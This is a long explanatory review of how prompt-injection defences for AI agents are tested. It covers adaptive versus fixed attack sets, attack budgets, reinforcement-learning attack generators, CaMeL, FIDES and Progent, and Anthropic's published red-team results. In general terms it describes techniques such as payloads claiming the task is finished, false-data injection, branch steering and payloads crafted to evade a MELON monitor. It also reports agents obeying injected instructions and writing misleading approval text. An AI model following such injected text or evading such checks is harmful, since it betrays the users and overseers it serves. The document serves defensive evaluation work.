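The fixed payload never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with any of these defences or with none, so a developer who tested only that payload could have reported perfect security.

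Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is too large a drop to dismiss as noise. Some of these defences help, though far less than fixed tests suggest. PIGuard was the most robust defence on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence.

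Knowing the defence helped the attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search bypassed MELON 76% of the time without any information about it. When the search was given an explanation of how MELON works, it found payloads that behave harmlessly whenever the agent is summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

People did even better than the search method. In the 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Still, the most successful person who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. The study left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, so it doesn't test the claims made for them.

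### Why a fixed attack set proves so little

The argument for adaptive testing comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs (often images) altered so that a model misclassifies them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified. They argue that a strong defence must also resist future attacks, within stated limits on what the attacker can do.

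In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences published at leading machine learning conferences, even though the defences' developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The later work by Nasr and colleagues on language models only partly contradicts this conclusion, because programs ran most of the attack loop but the researchers chose the method for each defence themselves.

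The logic is simple. Let S be a fixed set of payloads and A all the payloads an attacker could write. Since S is part of A,

share of tasks that some payload in S breaks ≤ share of tasks that some payload in A breaks

A fixed set can therefore prove that an agent is vulnerable, but a result of zero means only that those payloads failed. In most machine learning, a good test score predicts later performance because future examples resemble the test examples, but an attacker looks for payloads unlike the ones that failed. If the developer has also trained the agent on S, or on attacks much like it, the score is even weaker evidence of security. Adaptive attacks also only sample A, so surviving them doesn't prove that an agent is secure, but they are more informative because they search the parts of A likely to contain a working payload.

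For the same reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend using the best attack for each input instead of reporting only the attack with the best average. Suppose three attacks each break three out of ten tasks, and no two break the same task. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can use all three breaks 90% of the tasks.

A fixed set of attacks becomes a weaker test as models change. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that attacks replayed from Gray Swan's Arena now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a swarm of agents that search for new payloads in teams. Each team starts from a different strategy, and the agents share notes and can see one another's best attempts. The swarm found payloads that worked on models that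 had looked robust in the Arena, and all the models they tested were easier to hijack when a more capable model ran the attack.

The swarm's goals were deliberately harmless, such as making an agent that is booking a tutor also log a health reading. This separates a model's ability to ignore a stranger's instructions from its ability to recognise harm, but the results can't show how often the same agents would take a dangerous action. The researchers had switched off the protections that Google runs around Gemini.

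### One try or fifteen

Jain and colleagues saved every round of 945 battles in the 21 policy scenarios described earlier, so they can measure how much attackers gain from revising their first attempt. As in the competition, only the attacker remembered earlier rounds. The table gives the share of battles the attacker had won by each round.

| Tries allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
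|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after the first try would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising when the battles ended, so even 15 rounds were too few to show how high they could go.

Extra tries alone could produce this rise, as they did in CAISI's repeated attacks. To separate repetition from learning, Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with and without the attacker's memory, allowing 15 tries in both cases. The attacker won 13 of 36 battles with memory and none of 36 without it. The sample is small, and in two of the 13 wins the agent had approved code that the attacker had actually repaired. Even without those two wins, the difference is much too large to be chance, so in these scenarios the attacker benefited mainly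 from seeing why earlier payloads had failed.

Memory helps the defender too. In a separate experiment with an attacker running on Opus, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when the defending agent forgot earlier rounds and in 17 of 54 when it remembered them. Testers should choose the condition that matches the product. An email assistant that starts each job with an empty context, for example, should be tested without memory, because it would not remember earlier versions of a payload.

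### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers also retrain an agent on successful attacks so that it learns to ignore the payloads that fooled it. He et al. tested whether a tool that finds more working attacks produces a safer agent. They used RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published tools that train a payload writer with reinforcement learning, each to attack Qwen3-4B on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn. They then retrained copies of the model on the attacks from each tool. To test the copies, they attacked them on 40 AgentDojo pairs with one fixed attack and two adaptive searches that were not used in the training. They later repeated the test with a tool of their own.

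| Tool | Training pairs broken | Working attacks found | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE's tool | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

The last two columns give the highest success rate among the three attacks. In imitation training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no payload.

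After reinforcement learning, the strongest attack succeeded on 19 of the 40 pairs against the model trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the model trained on RL-Hammer's. Assuming the pairs are independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Training on PISmith's collection also gave worse results in both tests on Llama 3.1 8B, but only by one and two pairs, and it gave better results by one pair in the remaining comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that a larger collection doesn't reliably make an agent safer, but weak evidence that it makes an agent less safe.

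The 40 pairs were also hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose pairs that fixed attacks had already broken on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The 47.5% is therefore not an estimate for AgentDojo as a whole. But the highest rate for any single attack can understate how many pairs at least one attack would break, for the reason Athalye and colleagues gave.

The training method mattered at least as much as the collection of attacks. With the same 7,132 attacks, imitation training gave a rate of 12.5% instead of 47.5%. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks after imitation training (53.6%) than after reinforcement learning (60.8%) or before any retraining (61.9%).

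### Counting techniques instead of payloads

He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept finding the same few attacks. Rewarding a tool for every success does little to make it search further once it finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools include a measure meant to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist little beyond that one trick.

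To count techniques, He and colleagues first have a language model describe how each successful payload redirects the agent, leaving out names, amounts and other details of the task. A program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds 32 basic techniques that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate them. Another language model then grades how fully the known techniques explain a new payload, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. PIPETTE's attack tool earns an extra reward based on this grade:

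extra reward = (1 if the attack works, otherwise 0) × (1 − explanation grade)

A working payload that known techniques explain almost completely, with a grade of 0.9, earns 0.1. One with a grade of 0.2 earns 0.8.

The grades fit the suspected cause, a lack of variety. On Qwen3-4B, the techniques in RL-Hammer's collection got an average grade of about 0.20 for how well they explained a set of unseen attacks, and this barely improved as the collection grew. PISmith's grade stagnated or fell after an early point, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. But nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and the tools differ in other ways, including how many payloads they sample at a time. He and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. PIPETTE's collection was both the largest and the most useful for training, so a large number of attacks does no harm in itself.

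A test result can mean something different when techniques are counted instead of payloads. Suppose a tool finds 1,000 working payloads, of which 950 claim that the task is finished, 40 imitate a system message and 10 pose as an item on a to-do list. If the developer then trains the agent to resist the first technique, replaying the collection would show a 95% fall in successful attacks, although two of the three techniques still work. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking vendors who advertise thousands of successful test attacks how many techniques those attacks use. A useful report would give the number of techniques, the success rate for each and the rule used to tell them apart, because a finer division produces a higher count.

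Testers can also get variety by using several attacker models. When Jain and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in the conference reviewer scenario, an attacker running on GPT-5.4 won none of 20 battles, one on Opus 4.6 won 11 and one on Gemini itself won 15. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have missed the weakness. More broadly, they found that three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. This is weaker evidence for variety than it seems, because the three had three times as many battles and any change in wording made an input distinct.

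### Stating an attack budget

One objection is that real attackers have neither this much access nor this many tries. Some of Nasr and colleagues' attacks received a filter's confidence score after each attempt, and the reinforcement learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The objection is consistent with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for adaptive testing, which recommends testing defences intended for security against a realistic model of some adversary.

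Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with large resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Even so, successful searches often took little effort, with median query counts from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence. In *PIArena* (2026), which tested question answering, an adaptive attack needed about one to five rounds on average and took roughly eight seconds per sample.

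An attacker may also be able to practise on another copy of the product and send the victim only the payload that worked. This might not work, since only about two thirds of the attacks Jain and colleagues replayed succeeded again on the same model. But practice attempts and attempts on the victim are limited separately, so a cap on how many emails a stranger can send restricts only the attempts on the victim.

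For the practice budget, He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose a measure that they developed for jailbreaks and that works equally well for injection:

ASR@B = tasks broken within B calls to the target ÷ all tasks attempted

They recommend reporting the whole curve, because the ranking of attacks can change as the number of calls grows. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called TAP, in which a model refines the prompts, succeeded 60.5% of the time within five calls, compared with 43.5% for a method that tries random variations. Within 100 calls, the random method succeeded 96.0% of the time and TAP 91.5%. They count calls to the attacker's own model separately, because the target's provider does not limit those.

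A test with too few attack rounds can miss a complete failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models (2026)* describes direct attacks lasting 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so they would have passed a 200-round test.

The number of tries isn't enough on its own, as these three budgets show.

| Test | Tries per task | Attacker model | What the attacker sees | Told how the defence works? |
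|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues' search | Up to 800 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The system's outputs and a score | For MELON, tested both ways |
| Jain and colleagues | Up to 15 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agent's replies and the scorer's feedback | No added defence in the main test |
| PIPETTE's adaptive test | About 250 | A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model | Tool calls, their results and a score | No |

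Under the last of these budgets, attacks on agents with the full PIPETTE defence succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard pairs. That is a good result against an attacker that revises its payloads, but the attacker model was small and had no information about PIPETTE. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable attacker would succeed more often, and MELON's results suggest the same for an attacker with information about the defence.

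A developer can state a budget in two sentences, such as "The attacker used GPT-5.4, knew how our filter worked, and saw the agent's tool calls but not its reasoning. It broke 3 of 80 tasks within 10 tries each, and 12 within 100 tries each." Readers can then use the first figure if they think real attackers would get only ten tries, or the second if they expect attackers to practise.

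## Testing agents whose protection lies outside the model

Adaptive attackers have beaten most defences that rely on a model to notice an attack. Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and to let ordinary code decide which of its actions go through. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is useless in security, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that programmers cured SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious queries. Nobody can separate them inside a language model, so it has to be done outside the model.

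### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a design Willison had proposed two years earlier, in which one model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent then follows the right plan but sends the document to the attacker.

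CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. In Willison's example, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. **Plan.** The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. **Fetch.** An interpreter, which runs the program line by line, fetches the email and stores it. The planning model never reads it.
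3. **Extract.** The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It cannot call a tool or add a step to the plan.
4. **Label.** The interpreter attaches labels to the address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these record the value's sources and who may read it. Since the address came from an untrusted email, it is untrusted too.
5. **Check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, here that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user to approve the message.

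An injected instruction to forward the whole inbox would fail because the plan contains no such step. A false address would reach the policy check. Narisetty and colleagues report that agents with this protection completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without a defence, and that the models had to process nearly three times as much text.

### How FIDES and Progent differ

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also uses labels but whose planner chooses each step as it goes. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES hides it and gives the planner only a variable name in its place. The planner can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no is too short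 to carry injected instructions, so a policy can let the planner act on it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares every tool call, including details such as the recipient, with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each change would permit anything new. If it would, the change needs approval. Progent doesn't label data, and developers can add it to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require them to rebuild the planner.

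### A blocked attack and a permitted one

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, which involves summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. Once the user approves the extra permissions, the rules let the agent read 20 emails and post to that account. One of the 20 contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model follows the instruction and calls the email tool, but no rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary.

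The payload might also influence the model that writes the rules, causing it to propose allowing the email. The solver would flag this as a new permission, and the user could refuse it. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every request for a new permission. The rate was zero when a careful person reviewed the rules.

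Costa and colleagues give an example of harm that the rules allow. A user asks for a summary of three emails, to be sent to someone on Slack. The planner has read no untrusted text when it decides to send the message, so the policy permits it. But one email contains an instruction to write an empty summary, the quarantined model follows it, and the recipient gets an empty summary. A stricter policy could also require the message's content to be trusted, but that would block legitimate summaries of outsiders' emails too.

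Payments can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company lets its agent pay any supplier on an approved list, and a user asks it to pay whoever repaired the boiler. If an attacker adds a note to the repair log that falsely names another approved supplier, the agent pays the wrong firm without breaking a rule. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related attack called branch steering, in which false information on the screen makes an agent take a branch of its approved plan at the wrong time.

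### The June 2026 review

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, relate these systems to ideas from the 1970s. In Biba's integrity model, a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer change anything more trusted. FIDES applies much the same rule to an agent's context. Progent applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires.

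All these systems act as reference monitors, checkpoints that must examine every action, resist tampering and be simple enough to verify. Testers can check each system against these three requirements. For example, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that one version of Progent cannot check tools built into the agent, so it doesn't examine every action. Progent also uses a language model to write the rules, which makes it harder to verify.

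The review's main warning is that developers have tested these systems mostly against fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made other defences look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. The abstract overstates this by claiming that all of the systems have been tested only this way. The review itself mentions that Progent's developers tried adaptive attacks, which raised the attack success rate only slightly.

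Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own test of Progent around Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces. Their adaptive payload presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Workplace | No defence, standard payload | Progent, standard payload | Progent, adaptive payload |
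|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, but the last column is weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. The researchers never tried the adaptive payload without Progent, so the payload itself may have been weaker. They suspect that its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. They also didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which is the obvious way around a system like this. With Progent, utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model.

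### Whether the policy is correct and complete

A tester can check a policy without attacking the model. For each task, the tester lists tool calls the policy should allow and calls it should block, then submits both lists directly to the policy. The second list should include near misses, such as the right tool with the wrong recipient. A harmful call that gets through is a flaw in the policy, even if no known payload leads a model to make it. When Shi and colleagues tried Progent on a second benchmark, ASB, most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and handwritten rules stopped them all.

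The person who writes the policy should not know which attacks the test contains. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels fitted the benchmark exactly. They counted no successful injections with the policy on. That shows the checks work when the labels are right, but not that a developer would label a real mailbox correctly.

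Approval requests also need testing, because a user may approve something harmful. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got coding agents to merge malicious code they had not reviewed. The agents asked the user to confirm, but the deceived model wrote the on-screen explanation, which made the merge look safe. A tester should therefore show people the real confirmation screen and record how many harmful requests they approve. The number of requests matters too, since the CaMeL paper warns that users who see too many may start approving everything.

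### Whether labels survive every step

Choi and colleagues also studied attacks that supply false data instead of instructions, for example by making a stranger's text appear to come from a trusted colleague. They added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested them on GPT-5.2 with several defences. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the best defences, while false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. The false-data attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL, because labels were lost when the quarantined model extracted values from text. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all these attacks.

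To find such losses, a tester can plant a harmless marker in an untrusted document and follow it through each extraction, summary and saved file, checking the label every time. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, FIDES computes the new labels as follows:

- permitted readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y
- possible writers of the result = writers of x ∪ writers of y

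If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cal may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written in either document counts as a possible author of the summary. The tester should also test what happens when a label is removed because, according to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a single oversight could let a payload through.

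FIDES uses labels to control where data goes, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices. A tester can check for this by running the same task twice with different secrets and comparing what an outsider would see. Some differences are legitimate. For example, an agent that accepts an invitation only if its user is free reveals whether the user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent and counts only the leaks that an injection adds.

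### Which tasks are lost

Costa and colleagues measured utility on AgentDojo without attacks, using GPT-4o. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right sequence of steps depends on what the agent reads.

| Workplace | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
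| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy. A developer deciding whether to adopt FIDES would care more about the comparison with no policy, in which average utility fell from 84% to 50%. With o1, a stronger model at the time, utility fell from 84% to 61%, so better planners recover some of the loss.

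Other losses are deliberate. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test of CaMeL on a task like this with its policy checks off. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file asked for, and the injection succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the study, but its utility collapsed.

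The scores can also overstate what an agent can do. In one banking task, the correct outcome is to do nothing, so an agent that can't read the bill gets full marks. A tester should separate the failed tasks that the policy blocked from those the model got wrong, because only the second group is likely to improve with a better model.

### What the model can still be made to say

None of these policies would stop an agent from giving bad advice. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a research paper whose text leads a reviewing agent to praise it. The agent makes no unauthorised tool call, so CaMeL and Progent have nothing to block.

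Developers often leave such cases out of their results. One AgentDojo attack gets a travel agent to recommend a particular hotel, and Costa and colleagues did not count it as an injection because it changed only the text. Shi and colleagues excluded two hotel attacks from all their tests, arguing that an attacker who controls the information could falsify it without an injection. That is true of a hotel's owner, but a guest who writes a review can't change the hotel's price or address. Excluding these attacks is reasonable when testing whether the policy engine works, but a release report should include them. The tester can run each task with and without the payload and check whether the answer omits a fact or recommends something different.

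### The case for testing the model too

Many researchers want both the model and its external protections tested, because the agent still relies on the model's judgement when it chooses among permitted actions and writes answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that companies that deploy agents are responsible for sandboxing and access limits, but that model developers still have work to do against prompt injection.

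Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a robust model still helps when the controls are good, though the differences are small. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which were already fairly resistant. Progent cut these rates to 0.5% and 0.3%, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o with Progent.

The model's own resistance to injection may matter more when the controls fit the agent badly. Nguyen and colleagues adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work by typing commands, and tested each on five models with 200 attacked runs per model. Neither clearly reduced the attack success rate, whereas training the model to resist injection did. One possible reason the controls didn't clearly help is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that permits useful commands and blocks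 harmful ones. The researchers limit their result to their own adaptations, so it doesn't show that the original systems fail.

A tester can measure what each layer contributes by running the same attacks with the controls off and on. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES this way, 21 attacks succeeded without its policy checks and none succeeded with them. Those 21 would matter to a developer whose policy had a gap, because some of them might then succeed.

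## What a developer tests before release: Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic tests its agents with and without their outer protections before it releases a model, and publishes the results in the model's system card. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, covers agents that write code, call tools, operate a computer through its screen or browse the web. Gray Swan replays attacks from its competitions in one set of tests, while in the others an attacker gets 10 to 200 tries at each scenario. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

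Many of Anthropic's products use probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently. If 10% of attacks got past each layer and the failures were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But an attack written as a plausible business request might fool both, so a developer also needs to test the layers together.

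### Repeated tries against Opus 4.5

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates that rise much more slowly with repeated tries than the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts, where p is the success rate after one try and k is the number of tries. This is probably because the 4.7% success rate after one try is an average over scenarios that differ greatly. For example, if 63% of scenarios gave the attacker a 7.5% chance per try and no attack in the collection worked on the rest, the average would be 4.7% after one try but could never exceed 63%.

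| Tries | Same chance in every scenario | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

This two-group model fits all three results almost exactly. The real scenarios surely vary more, and other mixtures would fit too, but any of them would need a large group of scenarios in which extra tries hardly help. In the vulnerable group, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of success within 30 tries, so a developer should identify those scenarios and cut the agent's permissions there first.

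Results for the next model, Opus 4.6, also levelled off. According to SuperAlign's summary, attacks on an agent operating a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time after one try and 78.6% after 200, while the formula would predict almost 100% after 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-try rate to 57.1%. In the same tests, no attack on a coding agent succeeded in 200 tries, but later tests of newer models made that result much less reassuring.

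### Opus 5 in July and in September

By July 2026, Claude models resisted so many of the attacks in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that its scores no longer distinguished the models from one another. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic replaced it with a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan built from its indirect injection competitions. The new model, Opus 5, had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 tries, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

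In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, for a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, all chosen because they transferred well between models. If the old scenarios still averaged 2.0%, the nine new ones would have to average about 13.5% to produce the new figure. But Anthropic had changed the set-up so that an older model answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5, which could explain part of the rise.

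These are the September results.

| Model | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

On the same benchmark, Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing it with the July figure for Opus 5 would suggest that the rate had only halved.

Fable 5.1 did worst when operating a computer, where 4.1% of attacks succeeded after 15 tries, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. However, attacks succeeded in only five of its 7,124 runs, so a few different outcomes could have changed this ranking.

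The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, but with the classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. As Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Because the set-ups differed, small differences in the rates are hard to interpret, but Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is low enough that it was almost certainly more robust on this benchmark than the models at 24% or above.

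Anthropic reports scores only for models that the competitors had not targeted. Competitors tailor their attacks to their targets, so a targeted model tends to score worse than an equally robust one that was left out. Excluding the targets makes the comparison fairer, but the scores then measure how well attacks written for other models transfer. An attacker could practise on Fable 5.1 itself, so the 1.0% probably understates what a practised attacker could achieve.

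Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from users least often of the models Anthropic compared, which is another sign that refusing a harmful user and ignoring an injected instruction are different abilities.

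### Coding agents and a stronger attacker

Anthropic also tests its models against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then runs Shade, without further training, against the new models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Shade has therefore had far more practice on the scenarios than a real attacker would, but it has not trained against the new models.

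For Fable 5.1, Gray Swan added a stronger version of Shade that it had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios Shade broke at least once. All models ran with thinking on.

| Model | First attacker, no probes | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
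|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

In the same scenarios, Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much less robust against the second. A team that approved Opus 5 because the first attacker succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts would have known little about how the model would fare against a better-trained attacker.

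How well the probes protect a user depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Against the stronger attacker, they cut successful attempts on Opus 5 by 80%, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios. The probes would often protect someone who received a single malicious file, but not someone whose attacker could keep trying unnoticed. On Sonnet 5, they cut successful attempts by only about a fifth, so a developer can't assume that a safeguard will stop the same share of attacks on every model.

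Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test, because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and they risk being detected each time they try. It still plans to make the test with this attacker its main coding benchmark, which is a good decision because the first attacker had made several models look nearly immune.

### Computer use and browsing

In 14 scenarios where the agent operated a computer, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, or 0.07%. The probes did not change that rate. Computer use was Fable 5.1's weakest area on the Gray Swan benchmark, but against Shade the model did far better in computer use than in coding. The kind of agent that appears safest can therefore depend on who wrote the attacks.

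To test browsing, Anthropic built 110 environments and kept them out of its training data. Professional testers developed attacks on Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran those attacks against newer models in its Claude Cowork product, with ten attempts per environment. A program checked whether the injection had worked.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
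|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Cowork always runs the probes, so customers never use it without safeguards. Anthropic switched them off for the test to see what the model contributed. The comparison is good evidence that auto mode stops attacks of this quality. It is weaker evidence that auto mode would stop an attacker who knows how it works, because the testers wrote their attacks for an older model and did not revise them to get past the new safeguards.

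The difference between a model and a product also matters when reading The Decoder's July article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The September attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven environments when the safeguards were off. Auto mode stopped them all, but a company that built its own browser agent on Opus 5 would need an equivalent safeguard.

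### The older model that answers for Fable 5.1

Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were attacks on a different model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity risk, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers requests flagged for biology. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as both Fable and Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

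Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep these classifiers on, so the September scores include the fallback that customers get. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an older model took over in roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs and in under 10% of the others. The next table separates the results by the model that answered. Figures marked "about" are calculated from Anthropic's published percentages.

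| Test, without probes | Share answered by an older model | Attacks that succeeded on the older model | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding, first attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
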